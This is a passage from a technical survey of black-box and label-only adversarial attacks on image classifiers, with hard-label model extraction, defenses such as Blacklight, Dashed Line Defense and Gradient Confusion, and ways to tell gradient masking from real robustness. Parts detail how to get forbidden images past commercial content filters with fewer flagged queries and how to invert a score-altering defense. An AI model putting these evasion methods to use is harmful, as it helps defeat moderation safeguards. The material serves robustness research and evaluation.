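| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's typical change to a CIFAR-10 image was less than half the standard l2 budget of 0.5. Forcing a particular wrong class is harder. On ImageNet, the median change for a chosen class was 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while a white-box attack needed about 0.96. One likely reason is that the attack starts from an arbitrary picture of the chosen class and can get stuck at a part of the boundary far from the original image.

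They then attacked defended MNIST models. Two of these had no useful gradient because they turned each pixel black or white at a cutoff and passed the result to a random forest.

| Model | Largest change allowed | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled network | 0.3 in l-infinity | 1,000 | 86% |
| Distilled network | 0.3 in l-infinity | 50,000 | 99% |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.3 in l-infinity | 50,000 | 11.0% |
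| Random forest, cutoff at 0.1 | 3 in l2 | 1,000 | about 96% |
| Random forest, cutoff at 0.5 | 3 in l2 | 25,000 | 99% |

Distillation barely affected how many queries HopSkipJump needed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted the same attack on 89% of images. We would expect this difference if distillation had hidden the gradient and adversarial training had moved the boundary. Iterative FGSM, with full access to the adversarially trained network, succeeded only 7.4% of the time, less often than HopSkipJump, which saw only labels. The best white-box attacks then available did about as well as HopSkipJump.

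The higher cutoff gives one of the two random forests some real robustness, which is unrelated to gradients. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so raising a black pixel by little more than 0.1 crosses the lower cutoff, but crossing the higher one takes a change of about 0.5. Against the forest with the higher cutoff, the attack needed about 3,000 queries to reduce the median change to 3. The Boundary Attack's median change was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

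### Later attacks

RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) simplifies OPT's search when the attack has an l-infinity budget. It considers only directions in which every component moves up or down by the same amount. It starts with all components moving up, then reverses one block of components at a time, using smaller blocks as it goes, and keeps a reversal if the boundary is closer in the new direction. RayS needs no slope, but it still measures distances by binary search, which takes about ten queries each time.

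Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that an attacker can find out which of two directions has the closer decision boundary without measuring the distance to it in either direction. The attacker moves the original image the same distance in both directions and queries the model on the two results. If only one fools the model, the boundary must be closer in that direction. If both do, the attacker tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one.

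The best distance to try is the median distance to the boundary. Each direction then has an even chance of fooling the model, so the two results differ half the time. The attacker needs two attempts on average, or four queries. In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, the average was between 3.4 and 3.9.

With a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, this version of ADBA fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images, using an average of 686 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8%, with an average of 1,244. Wang and colleagues report only 12.7% for HopSkipJump, which seems too low. When Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50, its median l-infinity change after 5,000 queries was 0.017, well below the 0.05 limit. Wang and colleagues therefore probably used a setup less favorable to HopSkipJump or a version of the network that was harder to fool.

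Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) improved HopSkipJump's probes in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*. They found that the gradient usually has the same sign at neighboring pixels of similar color, but often not across the edge of an object. They therefore smooth each random probe within areas of similar color and leave the edges sharp. This concentrates the probes on patterns that the normal is likely to contain, much like drawing them from fewer dimensions. The method also reuses estimates from earlier rounds if the image has moved only a short distance since then.

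### When the labels are noisy

HopSkipJump relies on the same image always getting the same label. Randomized defenses violate this condition, and the binary search is especially vulnerable. If 5% of answers are wrong, an 18-query search has a 60% chance of getting at least one of them. After an early wrong answer, the search discards the half of the line that contains the boundary and never returns to it.

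*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured how label noise affects HopSkipJump on MNIST by randomly replacing some of the network's output labels. The attack's median change to the image was nearly four times as large with 5% of labels replaced as without noise, and six times as large with 10% replaced. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label helped, but at 10% noise the change was still about twice as large as without noise, and the attack used three times as many queries.

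PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical one. It assumes that the probability of the correct label falls along the line in an S-shaped curve, and it estimates the curve's center, its steepness and the overall noise level. Before each query, it chooses the point where the model's answer should reveal the most about these three numbers. It stops when further searching would use more queries than it would save in the next step.

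The next step is HopSkipJump's average of labeled probes, with more probes to make up for the noise. If each answer is wrong with probability η and the boundary is otherwise sharp, the average contribution along the normal shrinks from √(2/π) to (1 − 2η)√(2/π). The cosine becomes

cos θ ≈ 1 / √( 1 + πd / (2B(1 − 2η)²) )

To keep the same alignment at noise rate η, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many probes. This factor is 1.23 at 5% noise, 1.56 at 10% and 4 at 25%. It grows without limit as the noise approaches 50%, where the answers carry no information.

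In the MNIST test, PopSkipJump's changes were as small with 10% noise as with none, and it used just over a third more queries than HopSkipJump. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried it on networks that randomly switched off units, added noise to the input, or cropped and resized the image. In each case, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as HopSkipJump found on the same network without the randomness. The defenses therefore added almost no robustness, though at high noise levels an attack could take a million queries.

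### Recovering the whole network

All these attacks look for one adversarial example at a time. Cryptographers have recovered a network's weights from its labels, which lets an attacker compute gradients for any image. Labels do not determine the overall scale of the logits, so the attacker can choose a scale at which the gradient does not vanish.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, worked with ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the network is linear and its decision boundary is flat. Where a neuron switches, the boundary usually bends. The method uses these bends:

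1. Follow the decision boundary until it bends.
2. Measure the normals of the two flat pieces that meet there. To do this, shift one input component slightly and use binary search on another to get back to the boundary. The ratio of the two shifts gives the ratio of two components of the normal.
3. Work out the edge where the two pieces meet. It lies within the surface on which some neuron's weighted sum is zero.
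4. Find another edge that belongs to the same neuron. Two different edges fix the whole surface, just as two lines fix a plane, and the surface gives the neuron's weights up to an unknown factor.
5. Determine on which side of the surface the neuron is active. The next bend tends to be closer on that side, because an active neuron makes the inputs to later layers change faster.
6. Once every neuron in a layer is known, compute the layer's output and repeat the process for the next layer.

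The method assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and neurons, can submit any real numbers as input, and gets answers computed with high precision. The network must also have only fully connected layers with ReLU neurons. A service that accepts ordinary image files, with 256 levels per color, would not let the attacker submit arbitrary real numbers.

Carlini and colleagues report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons in four layers. The best earlier label-only method had handled at most four neurons. But according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the tests of step 5 on trained networks read the normals and the neurons' states from inside the network, so they were not a complete attack from labels. A later version of Carlini and colleagues' 2024 paper does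 include a complete attack, on a network with artificially constructed weights.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) also showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the extraction, because it rarely causes a bend. Finding an input where such a neuron switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, so the running time is not always polynomial in the size of the network, contrary to the 2024 paper's conclusion.

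Ito and colleagues found a way to carry out step 5 without new queries, using normals the attacker has already measured. A neuron contributes to the normal of the boundary only when it is active. They therefore compare the neuron's weights with the normals on both sides of many bends, and take the side where the match varies more as the active one. In a test on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method identified the active side for 506 of 510 neurons from 50 bends each, while the older method identified 337 from the same bends. Both methods had exact values for everything else.

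With this method, they were the first to completely extract trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and classified MNIST digits or pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack collected 400,000 bends for each six-layer network. Another paper from 2026, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, presents a way to group bends by neuron several orders of magnitude faster and extends the approach to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

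## How many queries does this take, and can a defender make it too expensive?

A defense that hides information can be useful even if it leaves every error in the model. On this view, the defender only has to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. Attackers pay for queries, and a service that detects the attackers can close their accounts. Someone trying to get one banned picture past a content filter may give up after ten suspensions, even if a researcher with unlimited access could have finished the attack.

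### What an attack costs

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports how many queries HopSkipJump and RayS need before their median change to an ImageNet picture falls to 8/255. The table compares these counts with those of other attacks, including the Bayes attack from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021).

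| Attack and target | Attacker sees | l-infinity budget | Queries per image | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to commercial models, 2026 | Nothing | 16/255 | 0 | 56–81% | Jia and colleagues |
| NES on Inception v3, chosen wrong class, 2018 | Scores | 0.05 | 11,550 | 99.2% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, 2019 | Scores | 0.05 | 73 | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
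| HopSkipJump on ResNet-50, 2019 | Label | 8/255 | 3,591 | about 50% | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| RayS on ResNet-50, 2020 | Label | 8/255 | 328 | about 50% | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Bayes attack on ResNet-50, 2021 | Label | 0.05 | 46 | 67.5% | Shukla and colleagues |
| ADBA on ResNet-50, 2024 | Label | 0.05 | 686 | 99.3% | Wang and colleagues |

The counts for NES, HopSkipJump and RayS are medians. The others are averages over successful attacks, so the Bayes attack's 46 queries exclude the third of images on which it failed. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used 800 to 6,400 queries in total to train a substitute model from labels, and then needed no more queries to attack each new image.

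The price of queries may have deterred attackers in 2017, but it is hardly an obstacle now. Commercial services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023). At that price, the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack used per image in 2017 would cost $1,200 to $1,800. Square Attack costs about ten cents per image and ADBA about a dollar.

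### Why large images cost more, and how attackers pay less

An attacker who measures scores along n random directions gets a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)), where d is the number of input components. To reach a cosine of c, the attacker needs

n ≈ d · c² / (1 − c²)

directions, so the cost of an equally good estimate grows in proportion to d. A cosine of 0.25 takes about 205 directions for a CIFAR-10 image and about 10,000 for an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 components.

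As with labels, drawing the probes from a subspace of m dimensions replaces d with m and multiplies the cosine by s, the cosine between the true gradient and the subspace. If n is much smaller than m, the resulting cosine is s·√(d/m) times the cosine from searching the whole image. A random subspace contains only its proportional share of the gradient, so s is about √(m/d) and this factor is about 1, which means the attacker benefits only if the subspace contains more than that share.

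Attackers can often save queries by searching only low-frequency patterns, which vary smoothly across the image. Shukla and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 using subspaces of under 1,000 dimensions, with an l2 budget of 20 and at most 1,000 queries per image. They fooled it on 66.7% of images using low-frequency waves, compared with 33.3% using random vectors. QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller subspace, also saves queries. Feng and colleagues tested adapted versions of both attacks on a face classifier behind the same defense, and QEBA needed 6,984 queries on average, compared with 30,934 for HopSkipJump.

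The best subspace depends on the target. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) kept the lowest 10% of frequencies for ImageNet and for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but the lowest 90% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

The Bayes attack uses Bayesian optimization, which looks for the maximum of a function in few evaluations by building a statistical model from past queries and using it to choose the next point. Bayesian optimization works badly in high dimensions, so Shukla and colleagues run it on a grid of at most 18 × 18 values per color and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Until the label changes, every query returns the same answer, so the statistical model can only steer the attack away from points it has already tried. This is close to guessing at well-spaced points, but it fooled ResNet-50 on two thirds of images, so many coarse patterns within a budget of 0.05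 must fool that network.

An attacker can use a substitute model's gradient as a first guess at the target's, then correct it with queries to the target. If the two gradients have a cosine of 0.25, the guess is worth about 20,000 two-sided score queries on an ImageNet picture. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator that proposes a change for each image. The training uses substitute models, so it takes no queries to the target, and the generator is then adjusted using the target's answers from earlier attacks. It can provide the starting point for a random search or the distribution from which an attack draws its probes. Similar methods learn a low-dimensional search space from a substitute.

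### Random noise in the input

Defenders can try to make each query less informative. A simple way is to add random noise to every image before classifying it. The scores for two similar images then differ partly by chance and partly because of the attacker's change.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tests this defense on CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and at most 1,000 queries per image. The defense cut the success rate of an l2 version of Bandits from 82.7% to 11.6%, but it cut the success rate of the l-infinity version of Square Attack only from 99.4% to 80.5%.

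Attackers can average the noise away by repeating queries. Suppose each returned margin has a random error of standard deviation r, and the attacker wants to detect a drop of size Δ between two images. After k queries at each image, the difference between the two averages has an error of r·√(2/k). For the drop to be twice as large as this error, the attacker needs

k = 8r² / Δ²

With r = 0.1, detecting a drop of 0.05 takes 32 queries per image, while a drop of 0.2 takes two. Attacks that take large steps therefore need less averaging, which may be why the l-infinity Square Attack lost so little.

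Doubling the noise quadruples k, but it also makes the model less accurate for ordinary users. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested two noise levels on WideResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Noise of 0.01 made the network mislabel 2.6% of the images it had classified correctly, and 0.02 made it mislabel 4.2%. Accuracy under Square Attack, with a limit of 2,500 queries, rose only from 46.4% to 53.3%.

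### Rejecting similar queries

Most query attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Blacklight, a defense from 2022, looks for this pattern. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of many overlapping stretches of pixels, and keeps 50 of them to represent the image. If a new image shares too many hashes with any earlier one, the service refuses to classify it. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts does not help an attacker.

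Blacklight stopped every standard attack that Feng and colleagues tried. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query rarely helped, because changes large enough to avoid detection also spoiled the measurements. The Blacklight paper estimates that an attacker who waited for the daily reset of its records would need about three years.

Feng and colleagues noticed that each refusal tells the attacker something about the detector. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), has two stages:

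1. Send test queries at different distances from one another to find the smallest spacing that the service usually accepts.
2. Run an ordinary attack with its probes and steps at that spacing. If the service refuses a query, draw another at random.

Wider probes are less precise, but they still measure the slope of a smoothed version of the loss. The next table gives results against Blacklight with a limit of 100,000 queries. NES and HopSkipJump had to reach a chosen wrong class, while the other attacks succeeded with any wrong label. SurFree is a label-only random search.

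| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10: success | Average queries | ImageNet: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |

Without a defense, NES takes about 900 queries on CIFAR-10, so Blacklight added less than a dollar to the attack's cost. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

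Making the detector stricter did not stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of ordinary images it wrongly refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also considered a service that answers suspicious queries with random labels instead of refusing them. An attacker could then get a wrong label by sending the same unmodified image twice.

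An earlier detector bans accounts and compares only queries from the same account. Square Attack needed two accounts on average to defeat it, and SurFree needed three. Attacks that rely purely on transfer send only the finished image, so such detectors have nothing to compare it with.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

Instead of refusing queries, a service can return altered scores. Two defenses from 2026 do this while keeping the predicted class the same.

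The Dashed Line Defense, which Fu and colleagues published in February 2026, changes the margin between the highest score and the second highest. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and cuts each interval into narrow bands. If the true margin lies a distance u above the bottom b of its interval, the service returns one of two values, depending on the band:

- b + 1.8 + 0.7u, which falls as the attack improves
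- b + 1.8 − 0.3u, which rises as the attack improves

Suppose the true margin is 9.0, in a band of the first type, and the service returns 9.9. The attacker finds an image with a true margin of 8.85, which lies in a band of the second type, so the service returns 6.945. The attacker keeps this image because the margin appears to have dropped sharply. The next candidate has a true margin of 8.3, but the service returns 7.11, so the attacker rejects it. The service returns more than 6.945 for every true margin between 6 and 8.85, so the attack is stuck unless a single step takes the true margin below 6.

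Fu and colleagues tested the defense against Square Attack on three ImageNet classifiers, using a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 2,500 queries. On WideResNet-50, the defense reduced the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 27.7%.

They also tried three adapted versions of the attack. One reverses direction whenever it stalls. This raised the success rate from 26.6% to 77.8% against one version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), an earlier defense that alters scores, but it achieved only 28.1% against the Dashed Line Defense. The most successful of the three, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse image to avoid getting stuck, and it succeeded 39.1% of the time against the Dashed Line Defense. However, it succeeded only 41.9% of the time on the undefended network, so it is a weak attack and a poor test of the worst case.

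An attacker who knows the defense's settings could respond much more effectively by inverting the two formulas. The first always returns a value at least 1.8 above the bottom of the interval, and the second a value at most 1.8 above it, so the attacker can tell which formula applied and solve it for the true margin. For example, a returned margin of 6.945 is 0.945 above 6, so the second formula applied, which gives u = (1.8 − 0.945)/0.3 = 2.85 and a true margin of 8.85. This calculation needs no extra queries, and none of the tactics that Fu and colleagues tested uses it. An attacker who does not know the settings would first have to estimate them from many returned margins.

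Gradient Confusion, from October 2026, has no such simple inverse. For each query, the service computes how the model's scores depend on the pixels. It then searches for a new list of probabilities that keeps the same top class, stays fairly close to the original, and makes the apparent gradient of the margin point as far as possible from the true one. Each query takes about 15% longer. On ImageNet, the changes to the probabilities add up to 0.58 on average, out of a possible 2, which matters to customers who rely on the confidence scores.

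The next table shows how often attacks limited to an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and 1,000 queries succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network. Random logit scaling multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query.

| Attack | No defense | Input noise | Random logit scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
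| Bandits | 98.0% | 41.5% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

When Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion, it took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended network. Most of these successes must have come from the first few guesses, before the network's scores could have helped much.

The gradient's wrong direction may be only part of the explanation. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the exposed gradient was on average about 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. The cosine of 27 degrees is 0.89, so an attacker who followed the exposed gradient exactly would still make most of the possible progress. The service solves a new optimization problem for each image, so its scores may also jump between similar images and hide the small differences that an attack needs.

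*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also reports two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer. An attack that averages ten answers per query succeeded on 24.0% of images, and one that reverses direction when it stalls succeeded on 30.1%. The ordinary l-infinity Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% against the same model, so the adaptations don't seem to have helped. Averaging could not have helped, because Gradient Confusion gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated.

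### Ignoring the scores

A label-only attack gets around both defenses because neither defense ever changes the predicted class. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defense neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks.

Such an attack can do well even with few queries. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, the Bayes attack fooled ResNet-50 on 67.5% of images. Under the same limits, Gradient Confusion had reduced the success rates of Bandits and SignHunter on a ResNet-50 to 35.7% and 20.2%. A defender who tested only score-based attacks would therefore greatly overestimate the network's safety.

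Label-only attacks also limit how much these defenses can add to an attacker's costs. On an undefended ResNet-50, ADBA needs about nine times as many queries as Square Attack, so altering the scores can raise the price of an attack only from roughly ten cents to a dollar. Returning only labels would raise it by the same amount, but altered scores still give customers some indication of confidence.

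This is gradient masking at the interface. The service removes the slope from its answers, but the decision boundary stays where it was.

### When some queries cost more than others

Penalties for suspicious content can raise the cost much further. Debenedetti and colleagues consider a filter that blocks forbidden images. A query is flagged if the filter classifies the image as forbidden, and it may lead to a suspension. An accepted query costs almost nothing. The total cost of an attack is

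cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. At least half the queries in the attacks they tested were flagged, including 1,789 of HopSkipJump's 3,591 and 244 of RayS's 328. Score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden image itself, so nearly all their queries are flagged until they succeed.

Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by changing how they search for the boundary. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere along a line of 1,000 small steps between an accepted image and a forbidden one. A binary search takes about ten queries, and about half of them are flagged. An attacker who starts at the accepted end and moves one step at a time may need up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to jump about 32 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back to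 the last accepted point and move one step at a time. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

The method works well for RayS, which uses most of its queries to measure distances. To reach a median change of 8/255 on three tasks, the modified attack needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but it sent two to three times as many queries in total.

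HopSkipJump benefits much less, because it uses over 90% of its queries for random probes around the boundary, and about half of these land on the forbidden side. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the probes with distance measurements. On ImageNet, this reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but multiplied accepted queries by about 1,400. By these figures, the change saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an accepted one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) presents a way to adapt both the boundary search and the probes to any ratio between the two costs.

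The actual ratio is hard to know, but Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one. Facebook, for example, allowed 1,000 photos in an album but restricted an account for a day after seven violations.

They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. It accepted only ordinary image files, so the attacker could not change a pixel by less than 1/255. This made the attack harder, and the median change was a visible 32/255. To reach that median, the original RayS needed 172 flagged queries per image and the modified version needed 79. At seven violations per account, an attacker would use up about 25 accounts per image with the original and 12 with the modified version.

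### When the higher cost is real

Having to use twelve accounts for one picture could deter attackers, even though the filter's errors remain. It would stop someone who gains little from each success, provided that new accounts are expensive and there is no cheaper attack.

Transfer attacks may require fewer flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note that preparing the image requires none, though the success rate is limited. Suppose a transferred image gets past the filter 10% of the time, and the attacker has many pictures to choose from. On average, nine attempts fail for each one that succeeds, so the attacker makes nine flagged queries instead of 79. At a 50% success rate, the average falls to one. Limiting queries cannot make this attack much harder, because each attempt uses only one.

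A defender who moves the decision boundary makes every kind of attack harder. HopSkipJump's results on MNIST showed that adversarial training can do this even if the model returns its true labels and queries are unlimited, but that distillation barely slows the attack.

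## How can one tell a masked model from a robust one?

An attack can fail against both a robust model and a masked one. To tell them apart, a tester can run several kinds of attack and compare the results.

A white-box attacker has the model, so they can do anything a black-box attacker can, including querying it, reading its scores and training a copy. The best white-box attack therefore finds at least as many errors as any black-box attack. If Square Attack leaves a model with lower accuracy than PGD does, PGD must have missed errors. The gap between the two accuracies is a lower limit on the model's obscurity to PGD, as Uesato and colleagues define it. For the unstable network that Li and colleagues trained with TRADES, this limit is about 16.6 percentage points.

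This comparison shows that the white-box attack failed, but not why. The cause could be masking, too few steps or a badly chosen step size. For example, HopSkipJump beat iterative FGSM on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, but better white-box attacks closed the gap. If more steps and restarts close the gap, the attack's settings were probably the cause.

### Four warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four results that should make a tester suspect masking:

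- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. Extra steps should help, so if they hurt, the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a small local peak of the loss.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so the success rate should be 100%. The ballot reader that kept 100% accuracy at a budget of 255/255 failed this test.
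- Random sampling finds errors where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.1 shows why random sampling should work less well than following the gradient. At a budget of 8/255, a step along the gradient's signs lowers the score by 9.6, while the best of 100,000 random changes of that size typically lowers it by only about 0.75. If random changes work better than the gradient on some other model, that model's gradient must be a very poor guide.

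Every masked defense that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of these signs, though they say the list may not cover every case. They also note that Mądry and colleagues checked for all four when testing their adversarially trained network.

### AutoAttack

Even careful testers can choose the wrong settings. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and others published a checklist called *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which recommends gradient-free attacks as a check for masking. Croce and Hein found that some papers that tried to follow the checklist still overestimated robustness. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defense, and designed AutoAttack to run without tuning. It has four parts:

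1. Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, runs for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD runs again with a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class. It tries nine classes in turn.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a white-box attack that looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, also tries nine classes.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

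An image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget so that it can search widely. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each cut, it resumes from the best point found so far.

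Changing the loss reduced accuracy more than automating the step size did. Across 43 models, average accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Under APGD, which sets the step size automatically, it was 54.00% and 48.53%. Where a fixed step did better than APGD, the best step was usually very large, which Croce and Hein attribute to masking. Similarly, on the rippled loss, a large step can pass over ripples that trap a small one.

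Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

Square Attack is in the set because it needs no gradient. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as unaffected by gradient masking. That is true when the gradient is missing or misleading, but the attack's random search still fails if the model's scores stay constant as the input changes. A tester with access to the model can avoid this problem by giving the attack logits instead of rounded probabilities.

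### Errors that AutoAttack can miss

Most margin losses have two terms, one for the correct class and one for the highest-scoring wrong class. If the gradient of one term is much larger than the other's, an attack mostly follows that term and may move in a poor direction. Talluri describes this problem, called imbalanced gradients, and cites an attack that separates the terms. That attack found more errors than AutoAttack in 16 of 20 defended models.

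Another check looks at the point where an attack stopped. Let δ be the change the attack has made and g the loss gradient at that point. If the loss were linear, the attacker could still raise it by

ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ

This value is zero if every pixel has already moved as far as the budget allows in the direction its gradient favors. A large value means the attack left a lot of room for improvement. Talluri's AUTO-ART software uses such a check to screen models before running slower attacks, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the check flagged had masked gradients.

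A low value is much less informative. If saturation has rounded g to zero, the formula gives zero wherever the attack stops. It also gives zero at a small local maximum of the loss, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere within the budget.

### Two compression defenses

Compression can remove an attacker's change along with other fine detail. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses that compress and rebuild each image before classifying it. Hyperprior is a learned compression model designed to keep the rebuilt image close to the original pixels. CRDR can also add plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to make the rebuilt image more realistic.

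The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. The PGD attacks took ten steps.

| Gradient used by the attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| Classifier alone, ignoring the defense | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| Classifier and defense together | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, treating the defense as the identity | 10.94% | 56.36% |
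| BPDA, using a network trained to imitate the defense | 0.98% | 47.62% |

Räber and colleagues call the attack in the second row black-box because the attacker does not know about the defense. The attack sends no queries and only transfers examples from the undefended classifier.

Against Hyperprior, every approximation of the gradient worked better than the exact gradient of the complete system. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradient with a random vector and ran PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 79.22%, compared with 78.92% for the real gradient, so the real gradient was hardly more useful than noise.

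For CRDR, by contrast, the exact gradient gave the strongest of these attacks. Its accuracy also fell to 1.30% when the budget rose to 16/255 and PGD ran for 400 steps, so the attack did not stall, as it had against Hyperprior. Some of CRDR's robustness therefore seems to be real.

But CRDR was much less robust than the ten-step attack suggested. At 4/255, its accuracy on 5,000 images was 36.10% after ten steps, slightly above an adversarially trained network's 33.20%, but it fell to 20.84% after 100 steps and 19.22% after 400.

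CRDR may also mask its gradient to some extent. Räber and colleagues found that the loss around attacked images had a standard deviation of 0.054 for the bare classifier and 0.316 with CRDR. With the realism turned down, it was 0.334, and accuracy after 400 steps was only 7.68%. Since the loss varied about as much at both settings, masking is unlikely to explain why the realistic version did better. Still, adding CRDR to eleven leading models from RobustBench lowered their accuracy in every case, so it is not a useful addition to adversarial training.

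### Kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to look for masking in models other than neural networks. A kernel machine compares an input with each training example and adds up weighted similarities:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K measures similarity and the weights αᵢ come from training. A random feature classifier approximates this sum with many random waves, which is faster for big datasets.

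SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, as expected when the gradient is informative. The exception was the random feature classifier based on the Laplacian kernel. The table compares this classifier with an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) that uses the same kernel, on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes.

| l-infinity budget | SVM under PGD | SVM under SPSA | Random features under PGD | Random features under SPSA |
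|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 90.03% | 86.66% | 69.48% |
| 8/255 | 82.89% | 88.32% | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 60.43% | 83.66% | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 40/255 | 11.37% | 69.24% | 71.15% | 8.07% |

Someone who had tested only with PGD would have chosen the random feature classifier as the more robust model at 8/255.

Yadav and colleagues blame the random waves. For the Laplacian kernel, the waves' frequencies come from a distribution that occasionally produces extremely high values. A wave's steepest slope is its height times its frequency, so a wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 can change the slope by 10 while changing the score by only 0.001. Such waves can dominate the gradient with little effect on the label. SPSA compares points farther apart, so these high-frequency waves mostly average out.

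The other models passed a fairly weak test. For most of them, SPSA used only 16 random directions per estimate, whereas Uesato and colleagues used 8,192. By the usual formula, 16 directions give a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient for a 784-pixel image. On the SVM at 40/255, this SPSA attack left 69.24% accuracy while PGD left 11.37%, which shows how much the attack could miss.

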